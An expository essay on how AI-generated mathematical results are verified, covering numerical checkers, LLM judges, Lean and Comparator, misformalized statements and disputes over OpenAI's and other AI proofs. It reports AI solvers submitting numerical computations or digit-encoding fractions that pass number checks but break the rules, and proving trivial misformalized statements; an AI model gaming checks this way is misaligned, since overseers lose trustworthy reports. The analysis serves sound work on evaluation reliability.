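On 9 June 2026 Roe obtained a presentation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 24 June David Turturean sent Epoch AI another, which GPT-5.5 Pro had produced in a software set-up Turturean designed. The verifier accepted both.

Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q₂* reported both results on 6 July. It called the answers likely to be correct, but said that the verifier's evidence for this problem was "short of a full proof" and that nobody had yet checked whether the AI systems could supply one. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, so Roe and Turturean tried to find out whether GPT-5.5 Pro could prove its own answer. On 28 July, the newsletter highlearningrate (2026) reported in *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* that they had a full proof and that Epoch AI had marked the problem as solved.

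The proof came at most seven weeks after the first accepted answer and five weeks after the second. It also required the attention of the person who had set the problem, which few benchmark builders could arrange for every submission.

The proof lets mathematicians rely on the presentation for groups outside the verifier's list, where they need it most. One use of the presentation is to count the extensions of Q₂ with a given Galois group. For the groups on the list, somebody must already have known what a correct presentation should give, because the verifier compared results against those known values. The presentation therefore gives new information only about other groups, and before the proof, a count for one of those relied on extrapolation.

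Epoch AI credits Claude Fable 5 with the first solution, although Roe and Turturean had started from GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. Two presentations can look different and still describe the same group, but someone has to show this before a proof for one covers the other.

Anyone with the exact exponents could also have run an easier check than a proof, by comparing the two presentations on groups that were not on the list, such as some with elements of order 29. A disagreement would have shown that at least one presentation was wrong, and agreement would have been further evidence, provided that the two systems had not made the same mistake.

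### Formulas that match a number

Most of HorizonMath's 113 problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a constant, which the verifier compares with a numerical reference value. Mathematicians use the term "closed form" loosely, so Wang and colleagues define it for the benchmark. They accept any finite expression built from fractions, roots of polynomials, constants such as π and e, elementary functions such as logarithms and sines, and the special functions in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. They exclude unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits and decimal approximations. Some functions in mpmath are so broad that many integrals are values of them almost by definition, so a mathematician can learn little from a formula that obeys the rules.

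The rules also forbid hard-coded constants and numerical root-finding. A language model judges whether each answer obeys them, and its verdicts have a large effect on the scores. For the five closed-model set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested, the table adds together the answers that passed every check and those that the judge rejected despite a numerical match.

| Model | Passed every check | Matched the number but broke the rules | Score with the judge | Score without the judge |
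|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 50 | 9% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 7% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 3% | 12% |

Without the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would appear to have solved more than half of the benchmark and to be twice as good as the model that actually came first. The numerical comparison alone would have measured mainly how often a model submitted a computation instead of a formula.

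The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved seven of the ten problems with known solutions and six of the unsolved ones. GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of those six. Four of the six new results are closed forms, and two improve on published bounds. One of the improved bounds is for a problem in which the solver must slide 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes to minimize the area they cover. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the record from 0.11481 to 0.10915. This kind of improvement needs no further proof because the program computes the area of the submitted arrangement exactly. A closed form that passes the check remains a conjecture until somebody proves it, but Wang and colleagues report that experts in the relevant fields have verified all six results.

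The published figures for HorizonMath are inconsistent. Adamczewski and Bloom cite it as having 101 problems, which was its size in an earlier version. In the current HorizonMath paper, a passage on efficiency gives the top model 15 solutions instead of 13. Thirteen is probably right, since it also fits the paper's figures for tokens (the small units of text that models produce) per solved problem.

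### How many digits rule out luck

Suppose a solver tries N formulas unrelated to the constant, and the verifier compares D digits. If the digits behave like random digits, each formula has about a 10⁻ᴰ chance of matching, so the expected number of chance matches is about N · 10⁻ᴰ. For a search through a trillion formulas (N = 10¹²), that is about 100 matches at ten digits and 10⁻⁸ at twenty.

HorizonMath's usual 20 digits therefore rule out a chance match in any search of realistic size. If the reference value were known to only 12 digits, the same search would produce about one match by chance, so an accepted formula would deserve much less confidence.

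The estimate applies only to formulas that are unrelated to the constant. The natural logarithm of 640,320³ + 744, divided by the square root of 163, agrees with π to 30 decimal places and then differs. So short a formula would be unlikely to come that close by chance, but a deep theorem about the number 163 explains why the two are nearly equal. A verifier that compared 20 digits would wrongly accept the formula as an exact expression for π.

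The estimate also assumes that the solver did not use the constant's digits to build the formula. The fraction 355/113 agrees with π to seven digits but takes six digits to write, so it is little more than a compact way of storing the number. Longer fractions can store more digits in the same way, with no limit on length. For a typical constant, there is a fraction with about ten digits each in the numerator and denominator that agrees to about 20 digits, and a standard algorithm finds it immediately. Because that algorithm does not try fractions one by one, the number of formulas a solver tried cannot be used to estimate its chance of success.

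HorizonMath's prompts show at most five significant figures of the constant, to discourage this sort of fitting. This helps less than it might, because if a prompt defines the constant by an integral, for example, a solver with a computer can calculate as many digits as it needs. The rules allow fractions, so the judge has to recognise any fraction that merely encodes the target's numerical value.

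It is useful to compare the number of digits in a formula with the number of digits it matches. The formula that GPT-5.4 Pro found for the integral with value 1.77425…, described earlier, matches 140 digits but contains only seven digits and a handful of symbols, so it is too short to encode the answer. Comparing more digits would also rule out the 20-digit fraction and the near-miss for π. Only inspecting the answer can catch a program that integrates numerically.

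A derivation makes all of this unnecessary. The derivation for the same integral reduces it to two standard values through substitutions and known identities, and a reader can check each step without numerical computation.

Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project on formulas for mathematical constants, required proofs in a public challenge that ran through July 2026. The organisers published the formulas, which anyone can check numerically to any precision. They accepted formal proofs, symbolic derivations in established computer algebra systems and, when they had time to read them, proofs in ordinary prose. Some of the formulas had no known proof. Entrants therefore started with the kind of numerical match that HorizonMath would count as a solution, and still had to prove the formula.

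### Should evidence short of proof count?

Epoch AI argues that accepting evidence short of a proof greatly expands the range of problems it can include. In its factoring example, the factors are certain to be correct, but there is no proof that the program's method is fast in general. Requiring one could exclude real breakthroughs. The number field sieve was for decades the fastest known way to factor large integers, and people set records with it even though they had only heuristic arguments for its speed.

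The inference depends on choosing the integers well. If the setter multiplies two primes that are very close together, a method Fermat described in the seventeenth century finds them almost at once. The verifier would then accept a program that factorises every integer correctly but contains no breakthrough.

In their paper on the formal benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom object that "passing the check is evidence rather than proof". They add that this evidence is only as good as the hand-written verifiers and, in HorizonMath, the language model behind it, whereas a formal proof would rely on one widely used checker. Both are close to the benchmark they criticise, Open Problems. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Bloom is on the Open Problems editorial board.

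Adamczewski and Bloom are right about what acceptance shows, but their format suits some questions better than others. A system in their benchmark has to prove or refute a fixed statement, but many problems ask the solver to find something. They met this difficulty with the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes three conjectures, one for each value. Nobody could have made such a list for the group of Q₂, or for a constant whose formula is unknown.

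A benchmark could instead require both the answer and a formal proof. Under that rule, both presentations from June would have scored zero when they arrived, although Epoch AI thought they were likely correct and one became the starting point for a proof. Such false rejects are a serious drawback if the aim is to notice quickly that an AI system has found something. A mathematician who wants to use a presentation in a theorem has to wait for the proof under either rule.

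## What does a formal proof checker guarantee?

A Lean proof of a formula for a constant covers all of the constant's digits, and a Lean proof about an infinite group covers all of its finite quotients, so neither leaves any cases unchecked. But the proof only establishes a statement that somebody wrote in Lean's language. If that statement differs from what the mathematician had in mind, Lean can accept a proof that doesn't answer the mathematician's question.

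### What Lean and Comparator check

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and defeated mathematicians for centuries, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. One way to write it in Lean is:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 2 < n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

In words, every even natural number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A solver has to supply a chain of steps from Lean's axioms to this statement, and the kernel checks every step. A chain with a gap fails, however convincing it looks to a reader.

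A benchmark must also make sure that the submitted file proves the statement it set. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator for this, a program maintained by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe these safeguards:

- The submitted theorem must be identical to the benchmark's own trusted copy.
- Every definition that the statement depends on must be unchanged.
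- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This also rules out `sorry`, the placeholder that Lean programmers write where a proof is missing.
- The kernel checks the whole proof again from the start and relies on no earlier check.
- Comparator compiles the submission in a restricted sandbox, and the AI system works in a separate container. Neither has network access.

A submission that passes proves the formal statement, unless a bug in the checking software let it through. Epoch AI writes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects that invalid proofs accepted because of them will be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise.

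If we delete `2 < n →` from the code above, the statement also covers 0 and 2. It is then false, because two primes add up to at least 4, and a few lines of Lean disprove it. Comparator would correctly accept the disproof, although the disproof has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

The effect of this slip depends on the benchmark's rules. If solvers have to prove the statement, nobody can pass, and even someone with a real proof of Goldbach's conjecture gets a false reject. FrontierMath Erdős also accepts disproofs, so the slip would produce a false accept there. Forgetting to require that q be prime would produce a false accept under either rule, because n = 2 + (n − 2) would then prove the statement.

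### How a formal statement goes wrong

Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, the library that supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library holds 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that do not match what the mathematician meant.

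The paper sorts them into three levels. At the translation level, the written problem is accurate and explicit, but the person translating it into Lean makes a mistake. At the underspecified level, the written problem is accurate but leaves something for the reader to fill in. At the source level, the written problem itself is not what its author intended.

| Level | Type of mistake | Cases fixed | Example |
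|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Overlooking that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that 3 − 5 = 0 among them |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | A wrong quantifier, or a hypothesis left out |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | "For sufficiently large N" left unsaid |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A "≤" lost when a later paper repeated the question |
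| Source | Mathematical | 1 | Erdős problem 728, which lacked an upper bound |

Translation mistakes make up 87 per cent of the misformalizations found so far. They are the easiest kind to find, because anyone who reads Lean can compare the formal statement with its source. To spot a mistake in the source, someone has to know what the author wanted. Source mistakes may therefore make up a larger share of the misformalizations that remain.

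Some of the translation mistakes are subtle. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem beginning "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true whatever it claimed about them.

The Lean version of a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems missed an implicit convention. The question is whether, given any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N with at least N^0.49 members each, you can always pick one number from each set so that their sum is composite. Green implicitly meant large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets are {1}, and 1 + 1 = 2 is prime, so the answer to the Lean version is trivially no.

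The lost "≤" comes from Erdős problem 918. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked about a graph whose subgraphs of a certain infinite size each need at most countably many colours. When Erdős repeated the question in 1969, he left out "at most", so the question required each of these subgraphs to need exactly a countably infinite number of colours. A subgraph with no edges needs only one colour, so no graph meets the later version.

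### Erdős problem 978

The contributors' attempts to formalise problem 978 changed the problem itself. Let f be a polynomial of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor into polynomials of lower degree. A number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by the m-th power of any prime. For example, 24 = 2³ · 3 is 4-power-free but not 3-power-free. The original question was whether, for k greater than 3, f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

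The polynomial f(n) = n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n + 8 does not factor. Here k = 5, so the question is whether f(n) is cube-free for infinitely many n. The first three terms equal (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2), a product of five consecutive whole numbers. At least two of the five are even, and one of those is divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8. Adding 8 gives another multiple of 8, which is 2³, so f(n) is never cube-free.

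This one polynomial would therefore disprove a Lean statement that the answer is yes for every such f. The disproof would not address the hard part of the question, which is whether large primes cause trouble. A mathematician would probably see that Erdős did not mean to include such cases, but the Lean statement has to exclude them explicitly.

After several attempts at formalisation, the question gained two conditions. The degree k must not be a power of two, and for every prime p there must be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). The second condition excludes the polynomial above, because 2^(k−2) divides f(n) for every n.

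The condition on k also excludes polynomials with no such obstruction. For example, n⁴ + 2 has degree 4, and at n = 0 its value is 2, which is not divisible by the square of any prime. It therefore satisfies the condition on primes, but a proof of the revised statement would not cover it. Someone who adds a hypothesis to remove trivial cases has to check what else it removes.

### How often accepted statements are wrong

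*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements with known answers, for which systems must produce Lean proofs. The audit found 14 statements that were unfaithful to their sources, and the paper treats this count as a lower bound. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were at least as hard. Four could not be proved as written, so no system could score above 96 per cent. The other three weakened the intended claim, and at most two of those allowed a trivial shortcut.

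By that count, false rejects were slightly more common than possible false accepts. If the rules also rewarded disproofs, possible false accepts could outnumber false rejects, because a system could pass by disproving any of the four unprovable statements that is false. The rate among open conjectures may also differ, since 34 of the 100 statements were simple ones meant to test definitions.

Misformalized statements can be much more common among accepted solutions to open problems than in the collection as a whole. Suppose that two of 100 conjectures are trivial because of slips in formalization. If an AI system settles those two and three of the other 98, two of its five accepted proofs are false accepts, although 98 per cent of the statements are right. This fits the experience at Formal Conjectures, whose maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and similar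 systems on the whole library. When people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations.

A proof can establish the intended result even when the formal statement contains a mistake. Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove the library's version of Erdős problem 124, which mistakenly included an extra hypothesis. The proof did not use that hypothesis, so it also established the intended statement.

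Even a faithful formal statement may capture only one reading of a problem. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, ran on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the results and found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, the ambiguity was in the word "density", which means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

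### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes. An internal model had found the arguments, helped people prepare the manuscripts, and then formalised the results in Lean.

The conjecture concerns the group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators that one can build from any group. Different groups can produce the same algebra. For example, the four rotations of a square form a group in which a quarter turn has to be repeated four times to get back to the start. In another group with four elements, repeating any element twice is enough, yet both groups produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra does determine the group if the group is countable, is ICC, and has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. ICC means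 that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates.

Refuting the conjecture requires two different groups of this kind with the same algebra. Zhou (2026) explains OpenAI's construction in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. The construction combines one group H with each of two commutative groups on which H acts. In one of the commutative groups, applying any element twice gives the identity, while the other has elements that must be applied four times. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so this difference survives in the combined groups and they are not the same. The algebra depends on the commutative group only through an associated probability space and the way H moves its points. OpenAI chose the two commutative groups so that these match.

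J. L. Nielsen then wrote a paper arguing that the disproof was invalid. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon on 13 September, Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and found two independent ways it failed. Nielsen had formalised both in Lean, without errors or `sorry`, and concluded that "the conjecture remains open".

Each side had Lean code that compiled. Assuming both used only the standard axioms, both sets of formal theorems are true and cannot contradict each other unless Lean itself is unsound. The dispute must therefore be about what the theorems mean. Either OpenAI's theorem does not mean that Connes's conjecture is false, or Nielsen's theorems do not mean that OpenAI's construction fails.

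To find out which, someone has to read the definitions, including those of the ICC property, property (T), the group von Neumann algebra, and what it means for two such algebras to be the same. Two algebras are the same if some one-to-one correspondence between them preserves addition, multiplication and the rest of their structure. Suppose the Lean code mistakenly required the correspondence to preserve only addition and scaling. Any two countably infinite groups would then count as having the same algebra, so the conjecture would be easy to "disprove", and Lean would accept the proof.

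The conjecture is false whichever of them is right about OpenAI's code, because Zhou independently constructed a different counterexample. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. The construction came mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools working under Zhou's guidance. It keeps both ingredient groups fixed and changes only how one acts on the other. Zhou revised and checked the argument and published it in ordinary mathematical prose, so readers can compare it with Connes's conjecture without reading any Lean definitions.

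Zhou used Lean only for selected parts. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's counterexample. A conditional proof takes some results as assumptions. Lean certifies that the conclusion follows from them, but people still have to confirm that the assumptions hold.

Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, records the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI. Nielsen's objection now matters mainly for a stronger result. Zhou constructed only two different groups that share one algebra, whereas OpenAI constructed infinitely many such groups, which answers a question that Sorin Popa asked in 2013. The evidence favours OpenAI here too, since Zhou compares the two constructions in detail and describes OpenAI's as producing the infinite family. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated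 Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cites one specialist report on the disproof, which judged the main construction sound and raised mostly notational points.

### The formal theorem, the printed proof and the announcement

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish among the proposition Lean checked, the theorem in the paper, and the announced achievement. A Lean proof certifies only the proposition. The paper may state a different theorem, or state the same one and argue for it badly.

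An early audit by Sienicki and Sienicki mistakenly reported that a lemma in OpenAI's paper on quantum parallel repetition used the wrong condition, although Lean had accepted the theorem. Quantum parallel repetition is the question of how quickly the chance of winning falls when two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once. The condition concerned the probability of losing a copy of the game, which the paper wrote as the probability of winning with a bar over the symbol. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was correct for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the paper, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it. Accounts that still list it as an error in OpenAI's proof are out of date.

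OpenAI's repository lists a Lean proof, with no `sorry` placeholders, of the main result in the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One of the two reviewers still asked for a major revision of the paper because several analytic steps were too compressed to check, though the reviewer found no error. These results are compatible because a Lean proof can establish a theorem even when its printed proof is hard to follow.

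Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the parallel repetition theorem in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed OpenAI's proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation, but expected to need some time to digest it. A Lean proof is enough for a problem setter who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but one who wants a new technique also has to read and understand the proof.

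An announcement can also include claims that the formal theorem does not cover. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. In its six papers, OpenAI also argues that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the accepted proof does not cover that claim.

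### FrontierMath Erdős and the case for formal benchmarks

Bloom chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 that were still open on his website in August 2026. The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems, because one problem supplies three conjectures and another two. When Formal Conjectures offered several versions of a problem, he picked the most representative one. If the problem itself was vague, he chose the question that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. He also reviewed each of the 18 statements that AI systems had formalised. Epoch AI said at the launch that these statements were fairly simple and had passed an initial review, but that its staff were not Lean experts and it was seeking more expert review.

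Each AI system may try each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and three days per attempt. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models tested resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, bringing the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. Bloom has written an informal explanation of each of the five solutions, so a person has followed these arguments in addition to the proof checker accepting them.

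One of those solutions, to Problem 74, appears to prove more than Lean checked. The problem concerns infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that any piece with n vertices can be made two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly f grows, such a graph could still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that for some slowly growing f, three colours are always enough. Lean checked only that such an f exists. The argument appears to work when f(n) is about log n divided by log log n, but Lean has not checked that growth rate.

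Adamczewski and Bloom call verification in this format definitive because "an accepted proof is a proof". This is true of the formal statement, but the formal statement may not match the original problem. In FrontierMath Erdős, anyone who knows Lean and the subject can check this by comparing the short public statement and its definitions with the original problem. Doubts about Open Problems are harder to resolve because they concern a private program that may be long and complicated.

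A formal proof is also more reassuring when the statement it proves existed before the solution, because nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the solution. When mathematicians announced counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, others confirmed both by proving statements that were already in Formal Conjectures. In the Connes case, by contrast, the model that found the argument also produced the formal version.

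Epoch AI says in its FAQ for Open Problems that it did not use Lean there because it feared bugs, wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean, and wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalise. It still considers Lean-based benchmarks valuable and expects formal methods to play an increasing role.

The results in *Formal Conjectures* support the concern about formalisation. GPT-5.6 Luna proved 26.5 per cent of the 100 statements with known answers when it had to write each proof in a single attempt without tools, and 62 per cent when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes. Claude Opus 5 went from 38.6 to 68 per cent. The tools may also have helped with the mathematics, but a score that more than doubles when a model can compile its code partly measures how well the model writes Lean. When GPT-6 Astra used up its budget on the other 66 Erdős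 conjectures, we cannot tell from the score whether it had no argument or had one it could not write in Lean.

The format also gives no credit for some results that mathematicians would value highly. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that one of the Erdős conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Mathematicians would often treat such a proof as definitive, because it would show that proving the Erdős conjecture is at least as hard as proving Collatz. Comparator would reject it because it neither proves nor disproves the Erdős conjecture.

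## What if the problem as stated allows an answer its setters did not want?

A Lean statement can match the written problem exactly and still miss what the setter wanted, because the written problem may have an easy answer that the setter overlooked.

### A missing bound in Erdős 728

The factorial a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. If a + b = n, then a! · b! always divides n!. Erdős and three colleagues asked how large the excess k = a + b − n can be if a! · b! only has to divide n! · k!. For example, when n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, k is 2, and the condition holds because 7! · 5! = 604,800 goes into 10! · 2! = 7,257,600 exactly 12 times. The target was a k greater than C log n for infinitely many n, where C is a constant.

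Choosing a = b = n meets this target. Then k is also n, which is far larger than log n, and the condition only requires n! · n! to divide itself. A verifier that followed the wording would have to accept this answer.

The size of C also matters. If C only has to be some small positive number, the answer follows from a published result on an earlier problem of Erdős. The result is that for almost all m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m, where k is about C log m for a small C. Taking n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k gives the required gap.

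One way to exclude the easy examples is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε above zero (Sothanaphan, 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*). In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to prove a version with this condition and C as large as you like. Sothanaphan, who translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

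The proof again takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, and treats each prime separately. By a theorem of Kummer, the exponent of the highest power of a prime p that divides the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 2, for instance, 7 is 111, and adding it to itself produces three carries, so 2³ is the highest power of 2 that divides 3,432, the number of ways to choose 7 things out of 14. The proof needs an m that produces many carries for every small prime, and none of the next k numbers can be divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. A counting argument shows that so few values of m between M and 2M fail that at least one must work.

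Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him which extra condition he would have chosen. The choice hardly matters here, because the a and b in the proof are both extremely close to n/2 and would satisfy nearly any sensible upper bound. Terence Tao also observed that the argument allows gaps much larger than any multiple of log n. When the setter's intention is uncertain, a result that holds under every plausible correction to the problem is more useful than one that holds only under the correction someone wrote down.

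### Two versions of Erdős 124

The November 2025 Aristotle proof of problem 124 matched the question on Bloom's website. But Erdős had asked two versions, and the website had the easier one.

The powers of 3, 4 and 7, including 1 for each base, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. One case of the problem is whether every positive whole number is a sum of terms from this list, with each term used at most once. The full problem covers any set of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

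The answer is yes, and the proof is short. By Brown's criterion, if the list is sorted by size and each term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, the sums include every positive integer. For any term x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), because the next power of d is at least x. Summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the criterion holds.

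In a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li, Erdős had asked the harder question of whether the sums still include every sufficiently large number when the lists leave out the 1s and start at any higher power. The bases must have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, for example, every sum would be too. The short proof fails here because, without the 1s, the terms below x can add up to slightly less than x − 1.

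Tao explained that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Nobody noticed that the omission made the problem easy until Boris Alexeev tried Aristotle on it. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom proposed keeping the problem open, putting the harder version in the main statement and recording the easier one as solved.

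An easy solution doesn't prove that Erdős meant a harder question. Bloom was surprised that Erdős had missed the solution, but said that Erdős had missed easy solutions before. The 1996 paper is better evidence, because it contains the harder question in Erdős's own words. Even so, he later published the easier version, and we can't be certain that he never wanted it answered.

### Erdős 741 and the meaning of "density"

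In problem 741, Erdős considered a set A of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density. He asked whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density.

The numbers whose first digit is 1 show why the word "density" is ambiguous. They make up about one ninth of the numbers up to 999,999 but about five ninths of those up to 1,999,999, and the share keeps rising and falling between these values as the range grows. Their lower density is therefore 1/9 and their upper density is 5/9, but they have no exact density.

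The disproof for exact density and the proof for upper density described earlier don't conflict. Exact density requires more of the original set but also more of the two parts, so neither reading implies the other. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the website now marks this problem as solved, even without an answer for lower density.

Problem 124 had an older and fuller statement to go back to, but Problem 741 may have no intended version to recover, because Erdős may never have thought about which density he meant. If so, reporting three questions with their separate answers is more accurate than arguing over which one is the Erdős problem.

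### How often valid answers miss the point

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI system built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia's AI verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then reviewed them. They found 12 too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200 as follows.

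| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three answers (31.5 per cent) were technically correct, meaning that the mathematics was valid apart from minor slips. A meaningfully correct answer also had to address the problem Erdős intended, either with a new argument or by citing a solution in the literature.

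Even a perfect proof checker would have removed only the 137 flawed answers. Thirteen of the 63 valid answers, about one in five, addressed the intended problem.

Most of the 50 answers went wrong because they used different conventions from Bloom's site. The site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. For example, a sequence is "complete" if every large enough number is a sum of distinct terms of the sequence, and "strongly complete" if this stays true after you delete any finite number of terms. Someone who proves the first property when the problem means the second has done valid mathematics but has not answered the question. "Convolution", a way of combining two functions of whole numbers, also has two meanings. One kind adds up products of the functions' values over all pairs of numbers with a given sum, and the other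 does so over all pairs with a given product.

Many of these misreadings were avoidable, so the one-in-five figure is probably too pessimistic for a benchmark that gives its definitions in full. Fewer errors came from the website or from Erdős's own papers, and better prompting would not have prevented those.

Problem 75 was one of these. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, which was not trivial. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Feng and colleagues learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. Checking for suspiciously short solutions would not catch every such case, because answering the wrong question can still take real work.

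A meaningfully correct answer was not necessarily new or important either. Nine of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, although Aletheia seems to have found four of those nine independently. One of these, for problem 397, solves a problem nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The other four solutions were new, but the experts judged that none would merit a research paper on its own. The team had at one stage counted nine solutions as new. Feng and colleagues found that the longest part of the work was establishing whether the solutions were new and answered the right question, rather than checking the proofs.

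### The Navier–Stokes prize problem

The Erdős cases mostly involve slips or vague wording. In the largest case so far, the setter deliberately included the disputed option in the problem.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The main equation is

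∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and f, an external force such as gravity. A second equation requires the fluid to keep the same volume as it moves.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is blow-up, in which the speed near some point grows without limit in finite time. No real fluid can do this, so blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing a real fluid.

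Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2000). It asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Option | The fluid fills | External force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
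| C | All of space | Any smooth force that fades with distance and time | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth flow with finite energy lasts for ever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth, repeating force that fades with time | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth flow lasts for ever |

Fefferman explained that he offered the four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

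A and C could both be true, if fluids with no external force always stay smooth but a carefully designed force can make one blow up. To disprove A, a solver must show that some flow breaks down with no external force. C is easier to establish, because the solver may also choose a force.

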